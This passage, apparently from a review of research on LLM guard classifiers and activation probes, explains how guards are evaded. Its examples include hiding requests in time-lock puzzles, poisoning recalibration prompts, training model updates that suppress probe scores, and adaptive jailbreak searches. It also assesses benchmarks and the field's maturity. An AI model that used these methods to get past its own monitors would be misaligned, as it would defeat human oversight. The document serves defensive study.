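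*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) had already found that fine-tuning often makes probes unreliable, while storing a model's parameters at lower precision mostly does not. It recommends retesting probes whenever the weights change. But the choice of test matters, since every probe passed when Shire and Kim applied that study's AUROC criteria to their own 18 tests.

### Recalibration and its weak point

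A simple repair is to keep the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, score them with the updated model, and choose a new threshold. In nine tests, this brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. However, the repair may not restore the old detection rate. In the test with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

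The stored prompts that the repair uses to set the threshold also give an attacker something new to corrupt. The repair sets the threshold to flag at most 1% of these prompts, or ten out of 1,000. If the attacker makes ten of them the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the threshold rises to the lowest of their scores and flags only those ten. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probes then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

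This attacker must be an insider or supply the stored prompts, and Shire and Kim do not show that anyone has such access. A developer could notice the damage by testing the new threshold on even a few dozen known harmful prompts.

An attacker who produces the model update can be more selective. Shire and Kim made 30 altered models, each trained to lower a probe's scores for one category of harm without changing its scores for the others. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts at the stronger setting cut detection by at least 10 percentage points. Neither the AUROC check nor an estimate of the false-alarm rate revealed the change. The attacker had to know the probe's weights, layer and threshold, which someone who publishes a modified open model would not normally know about a private guard.

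A check on 47 to 99 held-out harmful prompts per category did reveal it, and flagged all eight cases in which the stronger attack had cut detection by that much. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and they did not test it against an attacker who tried to evade it. It protects only the categories for which the developer has such prompts, and only while the prompts stay secret.

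## When the guard is weaker than the model it protects

Developers have fixed some of the failures described so far. Anthropic disabled its test string, and extra training made Shieldstral resist most new rebinding attacks, though an adaptive attack still got past it. But a theorem from cryptography and an argument modelled on Gödel's work in logic both suggest that some failures will remain whatever developers do.

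### A theorem about fast guards

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some language models, no prompt filter can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is like a locked box that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of work. The sender can make the puzzle quickly. Everyone else has to carry out a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. In a version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and publishes $n$ and a starting number $r$. To find the solution, one squares $r$ a total of $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

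$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

The sender knows $p$ and $q$, so they can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, with the primes 7 and 11, $n$ is 77. If $r$ is 2 and $t$ is 10, an outsider squares ten times and gets 16. The sender works out that $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and gets $2^4=16$ after two squarings. With primes hundreds of digits long, $t$ can be in the billions and the sender still needs only a few thousand multiplications.

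The theorem also needs a source of innocent prompts, such as a language model that imitates ordinary users. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A language model writes by choosing at random between likely next words. Given the same random bits twice, it writes the same text twice.
2. The attacker prepares a string of bits containing a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request, which they have encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the string looks random.
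3. The attacker makes the innocent source write a prompt, using this string instead of random bits. The result might be a long request for comments on a short story, much like the ones that ordinary users send.
4. The protected model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the prompt as usual.
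5. The guard reads the same prompt but doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

Recovering the string from the text is difficult because a word does not always reveal the exact bits used to choose it. For example, a word with a probability of 1/4 might be used only when two random bits are both 0. If a different word appears, the bits could have been any of the other three patterns. Ball and colleagues' method carries this uncertainty into the choice of the next word, so that a long enough text reveals the whole string.

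The proof shows by contradiction that a fast guard cannot flag the attacker's prompts noticeably more often than innocent ones, even by some method other than solving the puzzle. If it could, anyone could use the guard to test whether a string of bits contained a puzzle, by having the source write a prompt from the string and checking the guard's verdict. That test would be fast, which contradicts the assumption that no fast method can tell a time-lock puzzle from random bits.

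For any sufficiently fast guard $G$, an adversarial prompt $x_{\text{adv}}$ and an innocent prompt $x_{\text{inn}}$ therefore satisfy

$$\big|\Pr[G(x_{\text{adv}})=1]-\Pr[G(x_{\text{inn}})=1]\big|\leq\delta$$

where $\delta$ shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle get larger. If $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points and the guard flags 0.1% of innocent prompts, it flags at most 0.2% of the adversarial ones. Lowering its threshold would catch more of them, but it would block innocent prompts at almost the same rate.

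### What the theorem assumes

Nobody uses a model like the one in step 4. Ball and colleagues build it by wrapping an ordinary model in a program that recovers the bits and solves the puzzle, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out in their notes on a lecture by Gluch (*Lecture 18*, 2026) that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too broad.

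The theorem matters most to people, such as regulators, who have to filter a model they cannot inspect, because they cannot rule out a hidden mode of this kind. Ball and colleagues also argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a fair warning, but one example doesn't show how many theoretical weaknesses never matter in practice.

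The theorem may also require a larger difference in speed than exists between real guards and models. If the model can take about $t$ steps, the theorem covers guards that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some unspecified $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 1/2 and $t$ were a trillion, the guard would have to take far fewer than a million steps. A guard that takes 10 or 100 times fewer steps than its model might not be weak enough. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, cites Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and protects far larger models. This shows that real guards can be much smaller than their models, but not that the difference is large enough for the theorem to apply.

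The innocent prompts must also be varied enough to carry the hidden string. If each word carried 4 bits and the string were 8,000 bits long, the prompt would need about 2,000 words. Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, although cryptographers have studied the 1996 version for decades without finding a shortcut. A large quantum computer would break that version. Newer puzzles might resist one, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with those puzzles.

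### What the theorem leaves open

A guard as capable as the model could solve the puzzle too. Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons for setting this case aside. Such a guard could replace the untrusted model, and then the guard would have to be made safe. The theorem also leaves open whether an equally capable guard would work, but settling that would require knowledge of the model's internals, and prompts designed to fool the guard might still succeed. A company that mostly trusts its model and only wants a second check on each message has less reason to replace the model with the guard. Ball and colleagues have versions of the theorem that cover much more powerful guards, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key for the attacker to use.

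The main theorem doesn't cover checks on the model's answers. If the model in step 4 replies with readable instructions for a bomb, an output guard can flag them however well the attacker hid the request. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about outputs, in which even a guard with more computing time than the model fails, but it applies only to answers whose harm is very hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded. They accept that output guards are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so this theorem has little bearing on weapon recipes.

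Rewriting suspicious prompts instead of blocking them doesn't avoid all such limits either. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and is safe only below 0.5. The defence leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, or it would treat nearly identical prompts very differently. The result doesn't apply to a guard that flags or clears prompts, because such a guard can treat nearly identical prompts very differently, letting one through and giving a stock refusal to the other.

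The theorem's guard also has no access to the model's internals, though it might have been trained on the model's responses to many prompts. A guard with access to the internals might detect that a model asked to comment on a short story was instead squaring enormous numbers. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model, along with access to its architecture and weights. This is a reasonable warning about the worst case, but they do not prove that a guard with both would succeed.

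For the special model, an attacker can write such prompts about as quickly as ordinary ones, but the theorem does not estimate how hard they are to find for models in use. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four commercial chatbots had an exploitable mismatch between the computing effort of the guard and that of the model. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) reported a similar mismatch between the length of text that guards inspect at once and the length that models can read. Fairoze and colleagues say that their method has no formal connection to the theorem's construction, so their results are evidence that weak guards are a practical problem but do not confirm the theorem.

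### A Gödel-style argument against all guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, makes the much broader claim that any finite set of guardrails, however powerful, can be defeated by some prompt. His paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

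The preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a later version of Gödel's result that concerns the length of computer programs. The argument uses statements of the form "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. Such a statement is true for most forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer. If a checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and then output that prompt. This program would have to contain the number $n$, but if $n$ is a million, that takes only about 20 bits. Even if the rest of the program took 10,000 bits, it would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would output a prompt that the checker had verified no program that short can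 output. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement, although many are true.

The proof in Vassilev's preprint does not support its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof shows that the checker cannot verify a truth about the length of programs, not that it cannot tell whether a prompt is forbidden. If a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and the proof applies, but a one-line rule flags all of them without error. The search in the proof, as written, also goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length, so it assumes that a program can already tell which prompts are forbidden.

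Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a more careful account of when a perfect guard can exist. They show that a guard for a model that can produce any finite text can be free of errors if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text violates the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy against programs that do harm when run. For any program $P$, someone can write a new program that runs $P$ silently and then deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when $P$ eventually stops, so an algorithm that could identify every harmful program could also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so any guard for this policy makes infinitely many errors.

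That result requires outputs of unlimited length. If length is limited, a table of every possible text and its correct verdict would in principle be a perfect guard. The same reasoning applies to prompts of limited length, so Vassilev's extension of his claim to real systems is hard to accept if it covers every possible guard. But nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ texts of just 100 tokens.

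### What an existence claim adds

A proof that some prompt defeats every realistic guard would add little to the experimental evidence, since researchers have already found such prompts for the guards they tested. It would rule out a final fix, but developers would still not know how many such prompts there are, how long they take to find or how much harm they do. Amer and colleagues prove a result that favours the defender: for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks only an arbitrarily small share of permitted ones. They also show that no general method can construct these guards for policies that no algorithm can decide. Vassilev likewise notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find a prompt.

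His practical advice does not depend on the proof. According to NIST's June 2026 announcement, he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find.

The cost of each harmful answer also depends on how often the attacker can reuse an attack. If finding a working prompt costs $20,000 and it then works 10,000 times, each harmful answer costs $2. If the operator notices and blocks the prompt after ten uses, each costs $2,000. Detecting and blocking attacks quickly can therefore help a defender as much as making them harder to find. This works less well when a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, or when a government is paying. Attackers can also share the cost, since a weakness found in one company's system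 is often soon exploited in another's, as Vassilev points out.

### A larger guard

The most direct response to Ball and colleagues' theorem is to use a guard with about as much computing power as the model. If a guard normally costs 5% as much to run as the model, using one that costs as much as the model raises the total bill by about 90%. Users also wait longer. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests, even the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could detect their attack reliably only with 3 to 70 times the delay. Attackers can also more easily slow down a guard that writes long analyses, and a large guard can still check the wrong text or accept a forged record as real.

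Using the large guard only for messages that a small one flags would save most of the money, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. But it helps little against attacks that exploit the small guard's weakness, because the small guard clears those messages and they never reach the large one. An operator could also send the large guard a random 1% of the messages that the small guard clears. If an attacker got 100 messages past the small guard, there would then be a 63% chance that the large guard checked at least one. Most of the messages would still get through, but the operator would have a good chance of learning about the attack.

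### A guard that shares the model's internals

A linear probe avoids much of the extra computation because it reads activations that the model has already computed. If the model decodes a hidden request, the probe may be able to detect the result without repeating the decoding. This makes a probe the least computationally demanding way to narrow the gap in computing power, but the theorem does not guarantee that a small probe would detect what the model was doing.

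To use a probe, the operator needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. For a similar reason, Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should get access to models' internals. Shire and Kim's experiments showed that operators also have to retest a probe, and often recalibrate it, whenever the model changes. A separate guard that reads only text still gives the same text the same scores after such an update.

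### Several imperfect layers

If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. The second guard catches no additional attacks if it makes the same errors as the first. Using two guards can also increase false alarms, since two guards that each flag 2% of harmless messages may together block almost 4%.

In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues (2026) used the same guard to check both the prompts and the model's answers. Llama Guard 2 cleared 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. It then cleared 59% to 67% of the answers to those it let through, depending on the model, so 20% to 23% of the attempts passed both checks. With ShieldGemma, 79% passed the first check and 66% to 71% passed both. The second check helped, but much less with the weaker guard. These figures probably understate the second check's value, because they count every cleared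 answer, including any that were harmless. But the prompts were not designed to defeat these guards, and McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack usually succeeded even with guards on both sides.

Adding more fast input guards would not get around the theorem. The steps for solving a time-lock puzzle must be done in order, so a hundred guards running in parallel would solve it no faster than one. Multiple guards help more when they check different things, such as the prompt, the answer and the actions that follow.

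For agents, one of these layers can be a monitor that enforces a list of forbidden actions without error. Amer and colleagues show that this is possible if the monitor sees every action and can stop it, even though no guard can always tell from a program's text whether the program will take a forbidden action. Enforcing a rule that an agent may not send data outside the company's network, for example, takes little compute and doesn't require understanding any text. But this works only for harmful actions the developer can name in advance, and much of the harm an agent can do comes from ordinary actions, such as saving a file with dangerous contents, which a guard still has to judge.

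## Why the research is still early

Nearly all the experiments on LLM guards described so far date from 2024 or later. A new subject can still produce reliable results, so its age is a weaker sign of maturity than features anyone can check. A mature field has many studies, and other teams have repeated the important ones. Researchers share benchmarks, agree on what counts as a successful attack, and test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. They can examine the systems people actually use, and at least some defences keep working after attackers have studied them. Research on missed harm meets some of these conditions, while research on the other aims of guard attacks meets very few.

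### Few studies, few repetitions, small samples

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 272 papers on jailbreaks, defences and related topics up to May 2026. It sorts attack techniques into 22 kinds, only one of which is about the blind spots of defences. None is about causing false alarms or delays, because the review covers attempts to get harmful answers. By comparison, Kanwat's summary of earlier attacks on guards names four studies, the oldest from 2024. That list is incomplete, but it shows how little closely related work there was to cite.

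The numbers are similar for typed decision models, a new type of guard that, like Jev, picks from answers the developer has listed. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) found four papers that attack them. It also cites a review of the first 28 papers on these models, in which only 1 of 27 checked whether renaming the possible answers changes the decision. The new attack exploits that gap.

Many papers claim to be the first on their problem, a sign of a young field. Wang, Ji and colleagues described their June 2025 survey as the first holistic analysis of guards against jailbreaks. Six months later, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) described *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* as the first systematic evaluation of jailbreaks against complete systems with guards. Zhou and colleagues call their delay attack a new class of vulnerability. These claims shouldn't be taken too literally.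 Wang, Ji and colleagues had run nine attacks against nine guards before Xin and colleagues published.

Several teams have independently made guards classify harmful text as safe. But for target rebinding, slowing a guard down, and poisoning one through reported jailbreaks, most of the evidence comes from a single team in each case. Kanwat, who works alone, published the rebinding results only in October 2026.

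Samples are often small too. Kanwat's main experiment used 75 requests, the adaptive attacks used 50 or 20, and some side checks used 30. Samples of this size are enough to show that a strong attack works. For example, if an attack succeeds 30 times out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 89% to 100%.

Small samples are much less useful for showing that a defence does no damage. On 75 harmless prompts, Kanwat's trained guard with reserved tokens raised 2.7 percentage points fewer false alarms than the original, but the interval ran from 11.1 points fewer to 5.4 points more. Even a perfect score can mislead. Suppose a guard flags none of 500 harmless messages. The highest false-alarm rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

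$$(1-p)^{500}=0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.6%. That is six times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed their early test systems.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Shared benchmarks exist for missed harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guards in many subject areas and adds adversarial text to see whether they still flag harmful requests. WildGuard did best, with an average attack success rate of 19.8%. Kanwat's GuardRebind is also public. To study delays, Zhou and colleagues had to borrow three sets of tasks that other researchers had built to test agents.

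A public benchmark becomes less informative if guards are trained on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best guard overall, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but 33.8% of the new ones.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. A guard that clears almost everything would do well on the first set and badly on the second, even if it recognised harm equally well in both. Young's other figures make it possible to separate the two effects. Llama Guard 3, for example, correctly cleared about 496 of the 510 harmless prompts, and at most ten of those were new. It gave about 664 correct verdicts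 on the public set, so between 168 and 178 of them must have been for harmful prompts, out of 800. The same calculation for other guards gives the last two columns of this table:

| Guard and size (parameters) | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts flagged | Harmful new prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
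| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drop is real for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. For Llama Guard 3, the apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since the guard missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets.

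Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts, or very similar ones, in training, but says the data cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, as many present a harmful request as research or ordinary business, while the public ones tend to be blunt. Testing new prompts written in the blunt style would help show whether training exposure or style explains the results. Some labels are also debatable. One of Young's new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that clears this question is arguably right.

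Even with these reservations, Young's results are a reason to trust high detection rates less. In the BELLS-O comparison, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests with no false alarms, but that figure may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of requests. The results also make bypass rates harder to interpret. Kanwat counted only public requests that the guard already flagged when no attack was used. If guards recognise those requests partly from training, their verdicts on unfamiliar harmful requests may be easier or harder to change, and nobody has measured which.

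### How many refusals belong to the guard

A second problem is that most papers report only total refusals, without separating requests the guard blocked from those the model refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted the two separately and found that the guard's share depended on what text the guard was given.

They tested WildGuard in front of two open models, using 100 harmful requests rewritten as computer code or formal logic. When the guard read the rewritten request, as it would in a real product, it was responsible for fewer than half of the refusals. In one test it blocked 28 requests and the model refused another 34, so the guard's share was

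$$\frac{28}{28+34}\approx 45\%$$

WildGuard's share was 0% when the request was in a picture, which it cannot read. In the third setting, the researchers gave the guard the original request, before it was rewritten. The guard blocked 98 of 100, and its share was 99%.

No real guard would receive the original, because the attacker never sends it. But a researcher can easily supply it by accident, since test programs often keep the original request next to the rewritten one, or have only one field for both. The effect on the results is large. This table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer:

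| Model and type of rewriting | No guard | Guard reads what the attacker sent | Guard reads the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, code | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3, logic | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral, code | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral, logic | 51% | 31% | 1% |

WildGuard prevented harmful answers to between 9 and 20 of every 100 requests when it was given what the attacker actually sends. A paper that used the third setting would present it as an almost complete defence. Zhang, Guan and colleagues looked for the same mistake in other researchers' code. They found several programs that made it easy to make this mistake, but no published results inflated by it.

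The guard's share of refusals can overstate the harm it prevents, because the model might have refused many of the requests that the guard blocked first. The share is still useful for rereading earlier work, because a low rate of harmful answers does not show that the guard is hard to attack. In Mangaokar and colleagues' tests, Llama2-70B resisted some jailbreaks almost completely whether or not the guard worked, so the final answers alone would not have revealed that the attack had defeated the guard.

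### Jailbreaks against complete systems

Xin and colleagues tested ten well-known jailbreaks on seven models protected by guards that check both the prompt and the answer. They compared six guards, using 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. One jailbreak, TAP, uses a language model to keep refining a request. It succeeded on 98% of the prompts against Mistral-7B without a guard. With Llama Guard, only 8% of TAP's attempts got past both checks, compared with 28% for OpenAI's moderation service and 1% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used as a guard.

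One study of six guards concludes that at least one of them can detect nearly every jailbreak tested. This is weak evidence, because one of the six, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless prompt. The results for o3 are better evidence. It usually let through less than 5% of the attempts, though it also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. Many of these false alarms were on sensitive topics, such as the history of bomb technology. o3 also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per item, which would be a lot for a busy chatbot.

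The study suggests that success rates from tests on unguarded models overestimate what the same jailbreaks would achieve against a guarded product. But those jailbreaks were mostly not designed to get past guards, so the low rates are weak evidence of how well an attack designed to do so would work. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) shows how much difference targeting the guard can make. When GCG targeted only the protected model, Llama Guard 4 still recognised 92% of 50 harmful prompts. When the researchers extended the search to target the guard too, Llama Guard 4 recognised none, and Llama Guard 3 went from 100% to 2%. This was a white-box attack, so it is close to the worst case for the guard, whereas Xin and colleagues' tests are close to the best. Most real attackers are probably somewhere in between.

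### Different meanings of success

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count different things, sometimes under the same name:

| Study | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kanwat | Bypass rate | Harmful items that the guard normally flags but clears under attack |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | Attack success rate | Attacks that get past the guard and produce a harmful answer |
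| Xin and colleagues | Pass rate | Harmful prompts where the guard flags neither the prompt nor the answer, even if the model refused |
| Shi and colleagues | Attack success rate | Harmless pictures that the guard flags |
| Young | Accuracy | Correct verdicts on harmful and harmless prompts together |

A better convention already exists. Wang, Ji and colleagues report separate rates for getting past the guard and for getting a harmful answer. *SelfGrader* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector, uses both rates. For false alarms, Shi and colleagues separate the questions they used to prepare a picture from new ones. With the smaller change to the picture, their attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 98.4% of the time on the familiar questions and 78.4% on the realistic new ones. An older method scored 95.2% and 64.3%, so a test with only familiar questions would have made the two methods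 look almost equally effective.

Even with an agreed definition, results depend on how a test is run and scored. In Kanwat's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes gave several verdicts on one message. For two types of attack, the bypass rate was about 3% if any "unsafe" verdict counted as a flag, and between 87% and 91% if only the last verdict counted. Young ran the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma with seven prompt templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Hong and colleagues had a program judge identical answers again and found that the measured success rate changed with the description of the harmful request they gave the program.

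Unsurprisingly, studies disagree about individual guards. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, found that the ShieldGemma guards block far too much safe content. In contrast, Young found that they cleared about 95% of harmless prompts and missed more than half of the harmful ones. Kanwat's results for ShieldGemma agree with Young's. Both findings may be correct because the benchmarks contain different material, but a developer who read only one would be misled about how the guards behave on other material.

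Guards' verdicts can also change without a targeted attack. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added text to the guard's input the way applications add retrieved documents. This changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on user messages, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A study that plants an attack in a document therefore has to compare its effect with that of ordinary documents. If the attack changes 12% of verdicts and ordinary text changes 11%, the attacker's wording had almost no effect. Kanwat and Zhou et al. both included such controls.

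### Defences that pass their designers' tests

Researchers increasingly test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) requires this for every number it reports and names the defence it lacked the resources to test that way. It also tested published defences with harder attacks than their designers had used. SelfGrader's designers searched for text that would make it approve harmful requests, and no harmful request got through. *WARD* (2026), which describes a guard for web agents, reports that as the attacker got more attempts, its guard kept catching nearly all attacks aimed at it, while other guards failed more often.

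These are good results, but each comes from the people who built the defence, and the strength of an adaptive test depends on the search it uses. For example, Kanwat's trained guard would have looked strong if testing had stopped before the search guided by the guard's score.

Retraining a guard on successful attacks tends to help for a while. The dark-knowledge paper's own detector, LADE, recognised 96% of the harmful prompts after its designers retrained it with examples of attacks that had got past it. When they ran the search again against the retrained detector, detection fell to 48%, which was still twice the 24% that the original detector fell to.

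*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar experience with a commercial guard, which the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026 after training it on about 200,000 examples. By the end of June, monitoring had found threats that the guard missed. The researchers picked six of them and trained a new version of the guard for each. Three were new ways to disguise a request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese, and three were harmful subjects that the original training had not covered, such as gambling. The first guard was not necessarily useless, but its training needed updating within three months.

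Defences are most likely to last if they do not depend on detecting an attack. One example is a hard limit on the length of a guard's output. No comparable fix exists for missed harm or for most false alarms, because a guard has to classify text that an attacker may have written.

### Why researchers came to guards late

For a long time, the model was the obvious thing to study. Anyone could download a chat model and measure how often it gave harmful answers, and researchers could report a high jailbreak success rate without testing a guard. Young complains, as do Xin and colleagues, that earlier evaluations mostly looked at the model alone. Researchers also had few guards of this type to work with until Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Two months later, Mangaokar and colleagues published a paper on attacking a model and its guard together.

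Researchers still have trouble getting access to the guards in commercial products. Young left out OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. A researcher who tests such guards anyway risks losing the account and may not be able to tell the guard's decisions from the model's. Hackett and Garraghan avoided this by building their own guarded systems, and Davies and colleagues had accounts that were exempt from bans. Companies can study their own guards from the inside, as Sangfor did, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. As a result, most published numbers come from tests of open guards with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies knows how similar the commercial guards are to these.

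False alarms got little attention as a security problem because researchers saw them as a matter of user experience. Wang, Ji and colleagues evaluate guards on security, efficiency and utility. Security covers harmful requests that get through, efficiency covers delay, and utility covers false alarms. They measure delay and false alarms in normal use, with no attacker trying to make them worse. Xin and colleagues likewise warn that false alarms frustrate users. These concerns are reasonable, but they lead researchers to measure the average user's inconvenience rather than the most an attacker could cause. This view has begun to change. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues cited Shi and colleagues' work when they warned that an attacker could use overblocking to deny service.

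A chatbot user loses very little by waiting a few extra seconds, so delay attacks on guards became a serious problem only recently, when agents started to depend on the guards' verdicts. Zhou and colleagues point out that most earlier work examined only whether a guard reached the correct verdict.

### The case against calling the research early

One could object that an LLM guard is just another classifier under attack, and that researchers already know how to study those. People have attacked spam filters and intrusion detectors for two decades. Barreno and colleagues had worked out the main categories of attack by 2006, and in 2008 Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter so that it blocked legitimate mail.

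Researchers also know how to test defences. Zhang, Guan and colleagues trace how the testing standard developed. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a group of defences for machine-learning models had seemed robust only because the tests were flawed. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues required testers to adapt their attacks to each defence, and more recent work has applied the same standard to language models. McKenzie and colleagues showed in 2025 that automated attacks could defeat layered safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute showed in February 2026 that they could also defeat deployed ones.

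This objection is largely right about harmful text that guards miss. The finding that a determined attacker can get such text past a guard does not depend on one small sample or one research group, so better experiments are unlikely to overturn it. The older work also predicted much of what followed, including attacks that make a system flag harmless input.

But the older work covers only part of what a guard does. A guard reads its rules and the message in the same stream of text, so the message can offer it a second task to judge. It can also write an analysis that the sender can prolong. A spam filter does neither, and it usually has no second component behind it that might refuse the same message. Attacks that exploit these differences need their own experiments.

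Research on guards has also been slow to use known methods. Adaptive testing had been a requirement in the wider field for five years when the studies by Young and by Xin and colleagues were published in 2025, but neither study adapted its attacks to the guards. Peng and colleagues proposed training guards on newly reported jailbreaks 16 years after the attack on the spam filter, and two years later Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison the reports.

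### Which parts are early

The methods are the most mature part, followed by the evidence that attackers can make guards miss harm. What remains early there is measuring how often it happens in real products and finding defences that last. Research on the other aims is early by nearly every criterion:

| Aim | Who has studied it | Tests on guards in commercial use | Defences tested with adaptive attacks |
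|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Many teams, using different methods | Yes, on a few | Yes, and many fail |
| False alarms | A few teams, with separate methods for text and pictures | Only informal ones, mostly on malware scanning | No |
| Exhausted computing time | Mainly one team | No | No |
| Learning the guard's identity or rules | A few teams, each with a different question | Some, but the copying experiment probably measured the model more than a guard | No |
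| Corrupted training | Mainly one team for LLM guards, though others studied spam filters from 2008 | No | No |

A "no" in the last column means that nobody in these studies has yet tried hard to break the defence, not that the defence would fail. Some of the simplest defences, such as limiting the length of a guard's output or restoring a clean prompt template, may well hold up.
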